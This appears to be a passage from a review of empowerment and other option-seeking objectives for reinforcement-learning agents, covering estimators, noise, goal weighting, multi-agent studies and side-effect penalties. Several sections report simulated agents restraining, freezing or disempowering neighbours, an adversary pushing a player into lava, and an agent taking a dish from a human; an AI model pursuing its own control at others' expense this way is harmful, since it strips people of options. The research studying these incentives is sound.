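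Training the two policies separately had produced few achievements in Crafter, and it failed here too. The seeking policy did not reach the centre in Ant or consistently reach the blocks. This matters for acquisition in general because a tool the agent has not learned to use adds little to an empowerment estimate based on its skills.

Some estimators measure a different quantity altogether. Belikov describes methods that learn to match a state and an action with the state that really followed, and to reject following states taken from anywhere in the data. What they estimate is

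I(state and action; next state) = I(state; next state) + I(action; next state | state)

Only the last term concerns the agent's control. The other is high where the future can be predicted from the present, whatever the agent does. A policy trained on the sum may therefore settle in a few states that are easy to predict. This would again look like caution, although the agent might have very little control there.

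Belikov also warns that an agent could become fixated on a switch with many settings. This is a different kind of failure, which a better estimator would not fix, because the estimate may already be accurate. A switch that the agent can put into any of 1,000 positions in one move gives it about 10 bits of empowerment. On the open grid from the first section, where the agent can also stand still, it would need a horizon of 22 steps to have that many cells within reach. If the switch's position counts as an outcome, an agent with a short horizon therefore has a strong reason to stay beside it. Belikov's other example is a notebook in which the agent writes random symbols. Both are acquisition in a sense, because the agent keeps something that increases the number of outcomes it can produce, but those outcomes are useless.

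As a remedy, Belikov proposes giving the agent a battery that every action drains. When the battery runs low, the agent's movements become noisy or some actions stop working. Empowerment then falls, so the agent should leave the switch from time to time to recharge. The argument is plausible, but Belikov presents it as an experiment still to be done. It also depends on the horizon, because an agent that looks five steps ahead will not notice a battery that lasts for fifty.

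### Noise and errors in the model

Noise can stop the agent in the corridor from acquiring the key without affecting its caution. If the original trap and the three-step horizon stay the same, but an agent beyond the door lands in cell 5, 6 or 7 at random whatever it does, those three cells count as a single outcome because the agent cannot choose among them. Cells 2 and 3 both score 6, and the agent does not take the key.

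The same effect favours a few certain options over many uncertain ones. *The Geometry of Empowerment* compares a state from which the agent can choose reliably between two final states with one from which it can aim at three but sometimes misses. If an attempt at one of the three succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise ends in either of the other two with equal probability, the choice is worth 0.66 bits. The reliable choice between two is worth 1 bit, so an agent that maximizes empowerment prefers it. The three may be better for an agent that will later have to reach one particular state. All of these final states are absorbing, so the agent prefers a reliable choice between states it can never leave.

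The amount by which noise reduces the score depends on whether the calculation lets the agent react to that noise. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) illustrates this with a grid called the "Windy Bridge", which has a narrow strip of land on the left and a large open area on the right. A three-step bridge with water on both sides connects them, and an agent that falls in can do nothing more. Each move fails with a fixed probability and takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell instead.

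Open-loop empowerment drops on the bridge because many fixed action sequences from there end in the water. The score rises again past the middle, but an agent that always moves to a higher score never gets that far and stays on the small side. According to Tiomkin and colleagues, this seemingly sensible caution mostly reflects a calculation that underestimates what the agent could do if it observed its position before choosing each action.

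Their alternative, process empowerment, is a closed-loop version:

E(s) = max over reactive policies of I(final state; earlier actions and observed states | s)

With this score, the values rise steadily from the left side across the bridge, so the agent has a reason to cross. Without noise, the two scores are identical. As noise increases, both fall and the gap between them widens. With feedback, the agent therefore appears less cautious and acquires more space, though the wind is still dangerous. The bridge comparison covers only the scores, not the share of agents that would fall in while crossing.

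The formula counts information from the states the agent observes along the way as well as from its actions, which matters for caution because it can credit the agent with influence it doesn't have. Suppose the wind throws the agent into one of four equally likely, distinguishable pits on the first step, whatever it does, and the agent stays there. With a horizon of two steps, what it observes after the first step predicts the final state perfectly. The formula gives 2 bits, although the agent had no influence, while open-loop empowerment gives zero. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that the value includes the influence of noise. They say that leaving the observed states out of the logarithm could isolate the agent's own effect, but they keep them because this makes the formula easier to compute. Some of the gap on the bridge may therefore come from the wind rather than the agent's influence.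 SEE does not have this problem, because it measures only how well the outcome identifies a code drawn before the skill began.

Tiomkin and colleagues also tested a method they call "empowerment cushioning", in which part of the agent's behaviour comes from an "oracle" that solves the task when there is no disturbance, and the rest follows empowerment. The agent moves through a hallway with obstacles or around a circular racetrack, controlling only its acceleration. They report that the combination was considerably more robust to noise with process empowerment than with open-loop empowerment. Empowerment serves only caution here, because the oracle already supplies the goal.

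Errors in the agent's model can have either effect. Suppose the agent in the corridor wrongly believes that the trap is an ordinary cell it could leave. At a horizon of three steps, the trap then scores 4, which is still less than cell 1 because the trap is at the end of the corridor, so the agent avoids it anyway. If the agent instead believes that the trap is the entrance to the large room, it will walk in and never get the chance to correct its mistake. The opposite error, mistaking the real room for a trap, leaves the agent with less space but still free to learn more. Maximizing an estimated score does not account for this asymmetry unless the designer adds something that does.

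### Empowerment with a goal

An agent with a task cannot always stay where it has the most options. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani combine empowerment with a task by restricting which options count. They compute the usual maximum only over choices of action sequences whose average value for the task reaches a required level. A weight, μ, sets how strict this requirement is. When μ is zero, the planner behaves like an ordinary empowerment maximizer, and when μ is large enough, it takes the best route to the goal. The planner knows the grid and does no learning. In most of the experiments, a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side.

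The more weight an agent gives its goal, the fewer options it keeps open. On a 9-by-9 grid, average two-step empowerment is 1.93 bits when the goal has no weight, and it approaches zero as the weight grows. A planner that accepts only the best route has few choices left, particularly close to the goal.

The competition is easiest to see at a tunnel that is the shortest way to the goal but leaves the agent few options inside. With the weight μ at 0.03, the agent walks to the mouth of the tunnel and stops. At 0.04, it enters, takes one more step and stops. At 0.17, it goes through to the goal. The tunnel is as harmless as the one in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, and the agent never completes its task at the two lower weights, though Catenacci Volpi and Polani describe the stopping as caution. On another grid, an agent with a weight of 0.03 takes a longer, more open route around a tunnel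 and reaches the goal. Whether an agent with a low weight takes a detour or stops depends on how long the detour is.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani also tested whether taking a route that keeps more options open helps when the goal changes. After five to eight steps, they moved the goal to a random cell. The goal-directed planner, which had taken the more open route, and a planner that had taken the shortest route then replanned from where they were. Over 10,000 simulations, the planner on the open route did no worse and perhaps slightly better. However, this comparison covers only what happened after the goal moved, so it leaves out the extra distance the agent had already travelled on the longer route. Such a small advantage is only weak evidence that keeping options open is worth a longer route.

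In their last experiment, the agent can choose between two goals. To reach one, it has to cross a cell where it loses 1.5 points instead of the usual 1. The route to the other goes through noisy cells, where it slips sideways 20% of the time, compared with 1% elsewhere. With μ at 10.2, the agent goes through the noisy cells, as the best planner for the task alone would. With μ at 6.7, it takes the other route, giving up an extra half a point for better control. This is a measurable kind of caution, although the noisy cells contain no trap. In both cases the agent first walks up the middle of the grid, where both goals are within easy reach, and turns off only when it has to choose. The same preference for open options thus leads it to avoid the noise and to stay in the most useful position for as long as the task allows.

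## What happens when other agents share the world?

An agent that maximizes its own empowerment counts only what it can do itself. If it takes the only key to a room, its score rises by the same amount whether or not this locks another agent out. The formula has no term for the other agent's options, so the agent is indifferent rather than hostile to the other's losses. Acquisition can therefore become dispossession, which here means taking or holding something in a way that leaves another agent with fewer options. The single-agent key and tool experiments could not test for this.

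### What a neighbour does to the score

Belikov treats the formula's two terms as separate incentives, one for varied outcomes and one for predictable ones, and a neighbour can affect both. On the open grid, the agent has 2.32 bits of empowerment at a horizon of one step. A neighbour that always occupies the cell to the east removes one of the five outcomes, which lowers the agent's empowerment to 2 bits.

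Now suppose the neighbour is in that cell half of the time, at random. An agent that ends up where it started may have chosen to stay or tried to go east, and its empowerment is 2.09 bits. If the agent knew each time whether the way was clear, its empowerment would average 2.16 bits. Being unable to predict the neighbour therefore reduces empowerment by 0.07 bits. The reduction is small here because the neighbour interferes with only one of the five actions.

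A neighbour can also raise an agent's empowerment. If the neighbour's position counts as an outcome, an agent that can push the neighbour or block its way can bring about more outcomes, just as it can with a movable box.

An agent might respond to a neighbour by keeping its distance, by coordinating so that the two interfere less, or by restraining or killing it. An empowerment-maximizing agent chooses whichever gives it the most control, regardless of what happens to the neighbour. Mohamed and Rezende's agent kept away from its predator, but it had no way to stop the predator. Belikov's research agenda includes the open question of whether intrinsic rewards can also lead to cooperation.

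### Company and crowding

In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv asked when two agents gain from each other's presence. They put two L-shaped agents on an 8-by-8 grid with wraparound edges and cancelled any move that would make the agents overlap. Each agent sensed its own position and between 0 and 6 bits of the other's. Sensing more of the other's position raised empowerment, but only if the agents could collide. Larger bodies, which get in each other's way more, also raised empowerment, up to a point.

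These gains depend on how Capdepuy and colleagues measured empowerment. Their calculation ignores where the agent started, so on a wrapped grid a lone agent's final position gives no information about which way it moved. Its empowerment is therefore zero, and adding other agents can only raise it. Even with other agents present, the values stayed below 0.016 bits. A lone agent that knew its starting position and had a noiseless sensor would have 2 bits from its four moves, and a neighbour in the way could reduce that.

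In their second experiment, up to about 100 agents moved at random, and each sensed only how many others were nearby on each of four sides. Empowerment was highest at an intermediate density. In a dense crowd, the agents could hardly move. In a nearly empty world, there was little to sense, but this half of the result follows from the choice of outcome variables. Because the sensor detected only neighbours, an agent that kept away from everyone could not change what it sensed.

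The agents acted on their own empowerment only in the third experiment. Capdepuy and colleagues placed 1,000 agents at random on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Each agent sensed only the number of agents in the 7-by-7 square around it. After every million moves, the program used all the moves so far to recalculate the empowerment of each possible count, and each agent then moved towards the count with the highest empowerment.

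The agents gathered in dense clusters, some surrounded by a ring of other agents. In other phases, the clusters pulsed between high and low density, or the grid divided into areas of different density. Average empowerment sometimes rose quickly as a structure formed, probably because the structure made the effects of moving more regular, which reinforced the behaviour that had produced it. None of the structures lasted. The agents coordinated without a leader or a shared goal, since each maximized only its own empowerment. This is not evidence of cooperation, because the agents had no way to help one another and controlled only the number of neighbours they saw.

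### Two pendulums and a tendon

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, give each agent more physical control over its neighbour. In their calculation, an agent's own actions are a signal and the other agents' actions are noise. With a single direction of control, the score in bits is

E = ½ log₂ [1 + own influence ÷ (sensor noise + influence of others)]

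If the agent's influence is 15 times the sensor noise and no one else is present, the score is 2 bits. A neighbour whose influence is four times the sensor noise reduces it to 1 bit. The agent can recover some of the lost bit by moving to a state where its actions have more effect or the neighbour's have less. The formula does not distinguish between escaping the neighbour's influence and restraining the neighbour.

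To find the scores, the program works out how each agent would best spread its effort over possible pushes, given how the others spread theirs. It repeats this until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise its score by changing alone. Each agent then makes the push that most increases its own empowerment, assuming the others do nothing at that moment.

In the first test, two agents each had a pendulum with a motor at the hinge, and an elastic tendon joined the two tips. Each agent's outcome variable was the angle of its own pendulum, and it looked 1.3 seconds ahead. Shah and colleagues varied the strength of both motors:

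- When one agent was much stronger, it tended to reach the upright position and stay there, while the tendon restricted the weaker agent.
- When the agents were similarly strong, both could stand upright together. Each then usually had less empowerment than an agent that dominated a much weaker one.
- With very weak motors, neither agent stood up.

This is the clearest case of one agent restraining another when both maximize only their own empowerment. But the restraint may be a side effect. A controller with the explicit goal of standing upright would pull on the tendon in much the same way, and Shah and colleagues did not run one for comparison. The dominant agent's high score doesn't rule out a side effect, because a weaker neighbour produces less interference in the formula wherever the pendulums are. "Upright" is also defined loosely, as any angle within about 57 degrees of vertical.

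Shah and colleagues then had the right agent maximize the left agent's empowerment instead of its own, while the left agent still maximized its own. The left agent now reached the upright position over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not otherwise have done so. Giving the right agent a stronger motor helped further. The body and the tendon were the same, so in this setup, whether a strong agent restrains or supports a weak neighbour depends on whose empowerment the strong one maximizes.

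### A flock with two directions

In their second test, Shah and colleagues used a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed. Each agent turns towards the average heading of its neighbours, as in the standard model of such a flock, but can also add its own steering. The outcome variable was the agent's own heading.

Without the added steering, the flock soon flew in one direction and average empowerment fell, because the pull of neighbours reduced each agent's control over its heading. When every agent maximized its own empowerment, the flock formed two streams that moved in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. Most agents still travelled alongside others, even though each was preserving its own freedom to turn.

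The comparison doesn't include a flock with random steering, and random steering would also have disturbed the alignment. Random steering alone is less likely to explain the two orderly streams. The result also depends on the outcome variable. Shah and colleagues contrast it with earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, in which agents that kept open as many different future views of their neighbours as possible stayed together and aligned.

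In a variant with 100 agents, one agent, which Shah and colleagues call the "leader", maximized its own empowerment, and the other 99 also maximized the leader's empowerment. The 99 aligned with one another rather than following the leader, which moved against them. They gave up their own freedom of direction so that the leader could move differently from the group.

### Companions and adversaries

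Game designers have a practical use for an agent that takes account of someone else's empowerment. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used it to control a companion who helps the player through a dungeon. Two years later, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, reversed one sign to make an adversary. Both characters are greedy planners that know the rules of the game, and they choose the action with the highest weighted sum of three quantities:

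| Character | Own empowerment | Player's empowerment | Influence on what the player perceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Adversary | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The last quantity keeps the character able to affect the player. Each action fails more often as a character's health declines, so injuries matter before they are fatal. Without this rule, the companion would protect the player only if it looked far enough ahead to foresee the player's death.

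The companion shot an enemy that was about to attack the player, even when the enemy posed no threat to the companion. It did so as long as the player's empowerment had a nonzero weight, whatever the other two weights were. Guckelsberger and colleagues note that with a weight of zero, the companion would have had no reason to act. The companion also followed the player through a narrow corridor and tried not to block the way. Its own empowerment was low in the corridor and highest in the middle of the room, so it would have stayed behind if it had maximized only its own empowerment.

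The companion sometimes fled from the player, even though the player meant it no harm. It treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so being within the player's range lowered its expected empowerment. Guckelsberger and colleagues had to add a rule that made the companion ignore player actions that would probably kill it.

The weights also determined how cautious the companion was. When enemies threatened both characters but the player could survive a hit, the companion first saved itself, then killed the player's attacker. When the next hit would have killed the player, the companion gave up its own life. An agent that maximized only its own empowerment would have had no reason to sacrifice itself.

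The adversary's behaviour depended on its abilities. On a platform surrounded by lava, it first approached the player and blocked its movement. When it could push, it shoved the player into the lava and blocked every way back. When it could also heal, it still pushed the player in, but then healed the player just enough to keep it alive but too weak to return to the platform. Guckelsberger and colleagues explain that controlling the player added to the adversary's own empowerment. When they gave that empowerment less weight, the adversary let the player die. An agent can thus gain more empowerment from a helpless living neighbour than from a dead one, because it can still affect the living one.

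Changing the weights also changed how aggressive the adversary was. With the standard weights, an adversary with a gun stayed in its own half of an arena and shot the player only if the player came in. With much more weight on reducing the player's empowerment, it chased the player.

These studies are qualitative descriptions of particular scenes, and the researchers chose the companion's weights by trial and error. The studies show that the objective can produce such behaviour, but not how often it would in other levels or against different players.

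### A contested recharge tile

One scene in the 2018 study comes close to dispossession. Both characters could push and fight, and a single tile in the middle of the platform restored health. When the adversary's health was nearly gone, it took over the tile, pushing the player off if necessary.

The adversary's own empowerment gave it a reason to go to the tile. A map of that term alone, calculated for an adversary with half its health, has a clear peak there. But the full objective also rewarded the adversary for weakening the player, and pushing the player off the tile served both purposes. Guckelsberger and colleagues did not report a run in which the player's empowerment had zero weight, so their results don't show whether the adversary would have made the same push without that term. It might well have, since it could not use the tile while the player stood on it.

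None of these experiments shows an agent that maximizes only its own empowerment taking a contested object from a rival. The adversary contests a tile, but it has a mixed objective. The stronger pendulum maximizes only its own empowerment and takes nothing. Guckelsberger and Polani studied several agents with limited resources in a 2014 simulation. The companion paper cites that simulation as evidence that empowerment makes agents avoid death.

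A direct test could use two agents and one key that both need. Adding a second key that opens only the rival's room would help show whether an agent is indifferent to its rival or hostile. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment would have little reason to keep that key from the rival unless the rival's movements interfered with its own, while the 2018 adversary would have a reason to take it even without such interference.

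### Helping one person at another's expense

An agent can also reduce one person's control while trying to increase another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to maximize the empowerment of one simulated user rather than its own. The user shared a 5-by-5 grid with a bystander, and each walked towards a goal that reappeared elsewhere once they reached it. The assistant could move boxes that blocked their way, but its reward did not include the bystander's empowerment.

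The measure of empowerment here is a simple one. For each first move that a person could make, the program simulates three steps in which everyone otherwise acts at random. It then calculates how much information the first move carries about the person's final position. Yang and colleagues add these scores over an episode, with later steps discounted slightly, and define the bystander's loss as

loss = bystander's total with a random assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

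They count the bystander as disempowered whenever this difference is positive. For each level of ability, they generated 100 layouts and trained two kinds of assistant. The second kind worked towards the user's inferred goal instead of the user's empowerment. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Pursues user's inferred goal |
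|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These figures measure how often the bystander lost control, not how much. Even a tiny loss counts, so sampling error alone might produce losses in many layouts even if the assistant had no systematic effect. The rates of 27% and 31% are therefore weak evidence of a general tendency to harm bystanders. The layouts also put boxes around the user and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's initial path, so the bystander may have had more to lose than to gain when boxes were moved.

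The difference between the two objectives is stronger evidence. It is large for an assistant that can move any box, but not statistically significant for one that has to stand beside the boxes. The same abilities can therefore lead to very different losses, depending on what the assistant maximizes. More ability also did not always mean more harm. When the assistant that maximized the user's empowerment could move boxes from anywhere, its rate fell from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it then had more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander.

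The losses came about in different ways in the layouts where they were greatest. An assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it, though not in every training run. In a third layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant had no reason to help it because the user's goal never appeared in that spot. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident.

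The most direct test of making a neighbour powerless let the assistants freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. The goal-directed assistant froze the bystander repeatedly when it tried to move near the user. According to Yang and colleagues, the other assistant had less reason to do this because its calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random.

That assumption limits what the experiment can show about unpredictability, because if the calculation treats a neighbour as random whatever the neighbour does, the agent gains nothing by making the neighbour's habits more regular. The dungeon characters treated the player as random in the same way. In Shah and colleagues' calculation, the interference depends on how strongly a neighbour could push, not on what it usually does. Such agents can gain by blocking or disabling a neighbour, but these studies cannot show whether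 they would train it to be predictable. Of the group experiments, only Capdepuy and colleagues' third used scores that depended on how the neighbours actually behaved.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which a bystander must lose overall. Some actions help the user and harm the bystander by at least a certain amount. If the trained assistant chooses these actions sufficiently more often than the random one does, the total harm exceeds anything the bystander gains elsewhere. The result follows almost directly from adding up gains and losses, but it explains why a layout that merely allows such actions need not harm anyone.

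As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. They used 110 layouts in which each person had to fetch a key before entering the goal. The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached its goals more often, but the user reached its own less often. In the one layout they plot, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

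## Do other option-seeking objectives produce the same pair?

Researchers have also built agents that value future possibilities without measuring how much the agent's own choices determine them. Some of these agents avoid death and search for food, and in one simulation a disc used another disc as a tool. Similar behaviour can have a different cause, since an agent rewarded for making the world predictable also takes control of moving objects, although this can leave it with fewer options. Other methods penalise an agent for changing its options while it works on a task, instead of rewarding it for having them. These methods come closest to testing whether a designer can keep the caution and remove the incentive to acquire.

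### A force towards varied futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, approached the subject from physics. Their systems have no policy and learn nothing. Instead, a force pushes some of the moving parts towards states from which the future could unfold in more ways. If a path is a complete course of motion over a time τ, then the path entropy of the present state x and the resulting force are, apart from a physical constant,

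S(x) = −Σ p(path | x) ln p(path | x)

F(x) = T × slope of S at x

where T sets the strength of the force. The entropy is high when many different paths are about equally likely. Empowerment also starts from the variety of outcomes, but then subtracts the part that the agent's actions do not explain. Path entropy subtracts nothing, so noise can raise it as well as control. Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* describes an impulse to "seize control of future events", but the formula does not require any control.

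Wissner-Gross and Freer ran four simulations. In one, the force pushed a particle to the middle of a box. In another, a cart-pole task, it acted only on the cart, which swung a hanging pole up and kept it upright. They explain that the cart needs less energy to swing the pole to any other angle when it starts upright.

The third simulation imitates tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc is too wide to enter a tube in which a small disc is stuck, and another small disc lies outside. The large disc knocked the loose disc into the tube, where it hit the stuck one and released it. The large disc could then push the released disc around. The force acts only on the large disc, but the entropy covers the possible paths of all three, and a disc stuck in a tube has few possible paths. Releasing it therefore raises the entropy, just as a movable box raises empowerment if its position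 counts as an outcome.

In the last simulation, two discs in separate compartments each followed its own force. They lined up and pulled both ends of a string at the same time, which brought a third disc within reach of both.

Releasing one disc and retrieving another are examples of acquisition, since they enlarge what the other discs can do. None of the four simulations contains anything that could kill or trap the forced disc, particle or cart. The letter illustrates each result with a single sequence of events and gives no success rates. As with empowerment, the behaviour depends on the horizon. It appeared when τ was longer than the system's time scale, which for the pole is the time it takes to swing through half a circle.

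Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that the published formula cannot explain the simpler results. If time advances in steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. With Gaussian noise, each step's entropy depends only on the size of the noise, which is the same everywhere in these simulations. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts a particle along a line at every step. Each step adds about 2.05 bits, so ten steps add 20.5 bits. This total is the same wherever the particle starts, so the entropy has no slope and the force is zero.

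Kappen points out that the particle bounces off the walls elastically, which leaves the entropy unchanged. Walls that absorbed the particle could change this. The move to the middle would then come entirely from the walls, and one could call it caution. In continuous time, the path entropy is infinite. The obvious fix is to measure it relative to a reference motion, but the letter does not specify one.

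Kappen allows that the objection might not apply to the tool and cooperation puzzles if the calculation leaves some of the moving parts unobserved. The letter does not mention such a condition. The simulations evidently produced the behaviour, but Kappen's argument leaves it unclear which part of the calculation was responsible, so the simulations are weak evidence about entropy as a drive.

### Variety that the agent has to use

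The maximum occupancy principle also rewards the entropy of future paths, but here the agent chooses its policy, and the number of available actions differs from state to state. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2024, define the value of a state as

V(s) = average of Σ γᵗ [ α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action) ]

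The term with weight α rewards the agent for varying its actions. The term with weight β rewards it for unpredictable results, whereas empowerment subtracts that unpredictability. In most experiments β is zero, so only the variety of actions counts. The agent earns this reward by actually varying its actions, while an empowerment maximizer may find a state with many options and stay there.

A dead agent has only one action left, so it gets no further reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say their framework therefore contains a survival instinct. The strength of this instinct depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose a living agent always has three actions, two that leave it where it is and one that kills it. With α at 1 and β at 0, the best policy takes the fatal action 17% of the time if γ is 0.5, and about 0.1% of the time if γ is 0.9. The probability never reaches zero, because every action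 adds some variety.

The two harmless actions in this example have the same effect, so they would count as one option under empowerment. Under maximum occupancy, the agent gets nearly all its reward from switching between them. In a trap, such as a pit where the agent can still perform every action but none has any effect, empowerment is zero, but an agent rewarded only for varied actions loses no reward. It avoids the pit only if the designer also removes actions there.

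For the food task, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used a grid of four rooms with a food source in each. The agent has nine actions and can store 100 units of energy. It uses one unit per step, gains 10 units when it visits a food source, and dies at zero. Over 50,000 steps, the maximum occupancy agent visited all four rooms, and it went straight to the food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source, and one that moved at random starved before it had seen much of the grid.

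Feeding counts as acquisition because energy lets the agent do more, but it is also the agent's only way to stay alive. The task therefore cannot show whether the agent would collect something that gave it more options but did not help it survive. A better test would include a key to a second room that contains no food.

A second grid contains a mouse (the agent), a cat (the predator), a shelter and a single food source. The mouse often drew the cat out and then led it round an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy but risked capture when it was close to starving.

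Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the mouse with an agent that earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, like the survival agent in Crafter. They made enough of this agent's actions random that its average lifetime matched the mouse's. Up to 90% of its circuits round the obstacle were clockwise, while the mouse used both directions about equally. Both objectives thus produced caution, and maximum occupancy also produced more ways of escaping.

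In some tasks, the reward for variety also made the agent take more risks. A cart-pole agent died if the pole tilted by more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the edge of its track. The survival agent kept the pole nearly upright, as far as possible from both dangers. The maximum occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side and used much more of the track, including places close to the edge. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this behaviour as "somewhat risky". In another version, pushes sometimes failed in the right half of the track. With β above zero, the agent was drawn to that half, which could shorten its life significantly, depending on the settings.

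They also applied the principle to a simulated four-legged robot, which died if its body touched the ground. It learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump. When it had to eat, it went directly to a distant food source, then wandered away.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then ran greedy empowerment maximizers in the grid of four rooms, with a horizon of five steps, and in the cart-pole task, with a horizon of three. In the grid, the agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. In the cart-pole task, it kept the pole upright. They conclude that empowerment produces little variety. That fairly describes these two agents, but a learner that added up empowerment over many steps might have left its room. The empowerment agents also differed from the paper's other agents in how they used their options, but in the grid both kinds went to the food when their energy was low.

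A task with a pet shows how the β term can affect another creature. The agent can open or close a fence by pressing a lever, and the pet moves at random within the space it has. With β at 0, the agent pressed the lever to vary its actions, and the fence was open about half the time. With β equal to α, it left the fence open almost all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some variety in its own actions. But the pet's freedom has value for the agent only because the pet's movements are unpredictable, so a machine moving at random behind the fence would have had the same effect.

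### Making the world predictable

An agent that disliked surprises would have a reason to shut the fence. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, trained agents of this kind with a method they call IC2. The agent sees only part of its world at a time, so it maintains a belief, a set of probabilities for everything its model tracks, including objects out of view. Let q be the current belief and q̄ the average of all beliefs so far in the episode. The reward is

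r = average over q of [ log q̄ − log q ]

The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the current belief matches the average. Suppose the agent watches a particle that moves evenly among four cells. At each moment it knows exactly where the particle is, but the average belief is spread over all four cells, so the reward is −2 bits. If the agent stops the particle, the average gradually concentrates on one cell and the reward rises towards zero.

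A belief that is always equally vague also matches its average, so the formula alone does not rule out an agent that hides and never looks. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore needed experiments to see what the agent would do. They also trained a separate exploration policy to visit places where the model predicted badly, so the model would learn that moving objects exist.

The first world has one empty room and one room with moving particles. The agent can stop a particle for good by "tagging" it. The IC2 agent sought out the particles and stopped them. An agent trained with an earlier method, which rewards only predictable observations, often hid in the empty room. An agent rewarded for gaining information found and watched the particles but did not stop them.

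The other two worlds are three-dimensional. In a scene from the game Doom, the agent stands in the centre of an arena, where it can turn and shoot at approaching monsters. The IC2 agent kept turning and shot them reliably. In the other world, it walked up to a bouncing box and froze it. Rhinehart and colleagues trained each agent three times and tested it in 50 episodes per run. IC2 controlled the moving objects better than either the information-seeking agent or the agent rewarded for predictable observations.

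In both the shooting and the capture of the box, the agent removed a source of uncertainty, though an observer could easily call the first caution and the second acquisition. The agent had as much reason to do this to a harmless object as to a dangerous one, and it stopped the particles in the first world even though they could not hurt it. It also gained no use of a frozen box or a tagged particle.

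An empowerment maximizer, by contrast, would do better to stay near the particle and keep the choice of whether to stop it, unless the particle gets in its way. This is much like the agent that stands on a key without picking it up.

Rhinehart and colleagues also trained agents with Zhao and colleagues' estimate of empowerment as the reward. In the worlds with particles and the box, these agents looked at the moving objects somewhat more often than a random policy did, but did not bring them under control. This fits the reasoning above, but a poor estimate of empowerment could also explain it, because Zhao and colleagues developed their method for balancing tasks, not for worlds the agent sees only in part.

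An objective that rewards making the world predictable could endanger others. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with such objectives in one place would probably learn to trap or disable one another, and that a robot among living things might learn to trap or destroy them. They add that the robot might cooperate instead if it estimated that this would reduce uncertainty more. These are predictions, since their experiments did not include other learning agents, but the agent's treatment of the particles and monsters makes them plausible. Such behavior would not require an objective that rewards having more options.

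### Penalising lost options

Research on side effects, the unintended damage an agent does while pursuing a task, offers a way to separate caution from acquisition, which empowerment combines in one number. The agent keeps its ordinary reward, and the designer subtracts a penalty when the agent closes off possibilities.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as R(x; y) = γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs in a deterministic world. It is zero if the agent can never get there. The penalty compares the current state with a baseline state:

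penalty = average over all states y of max( R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0 )

reward = task reward − β × penalty

Because of the max, only states that have become harder to reach add to the penalty, and states that have become easier to reach do not offset them. In the earlier Sokoban room, if γ is 1 and the baseline is the start, pushing the box to a wall leaves 120 of the 600 combinations of positions reachable, for a penalty of 0.80, while pushing it into a corner leaves 24, for a penalty of 0.96. A cruder penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the start would be 1 in both cases, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the wall.

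Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can push it back. Scores ranged from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the best. The agent with no penalty and the agent with the cruder penalty both scored 0, while the agent with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1.

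The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. In one test, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry human. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent deprived the human of the meal by taking the dish off the belt, because states with the dish would be unreachable once it was eaten. The agent scored 0, compared with 0.8 for an agent without a penalty.

Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This solved the sushi problem but created a different one. In a third environment, the agent was rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With γ at 0.99, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to break, because the vase was broken in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, and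 then following the consequences of both choices.

The scores are averages over 20 runs, with β chosen separately for each penalty and world to give the best result on the hidden measure of performance. They therefore show what each penalty can achieve with a well-chosen weight, which a designer might not find without knowing the side effects in advance. Even the better baseline fails to penalize some side effects. For example, an agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

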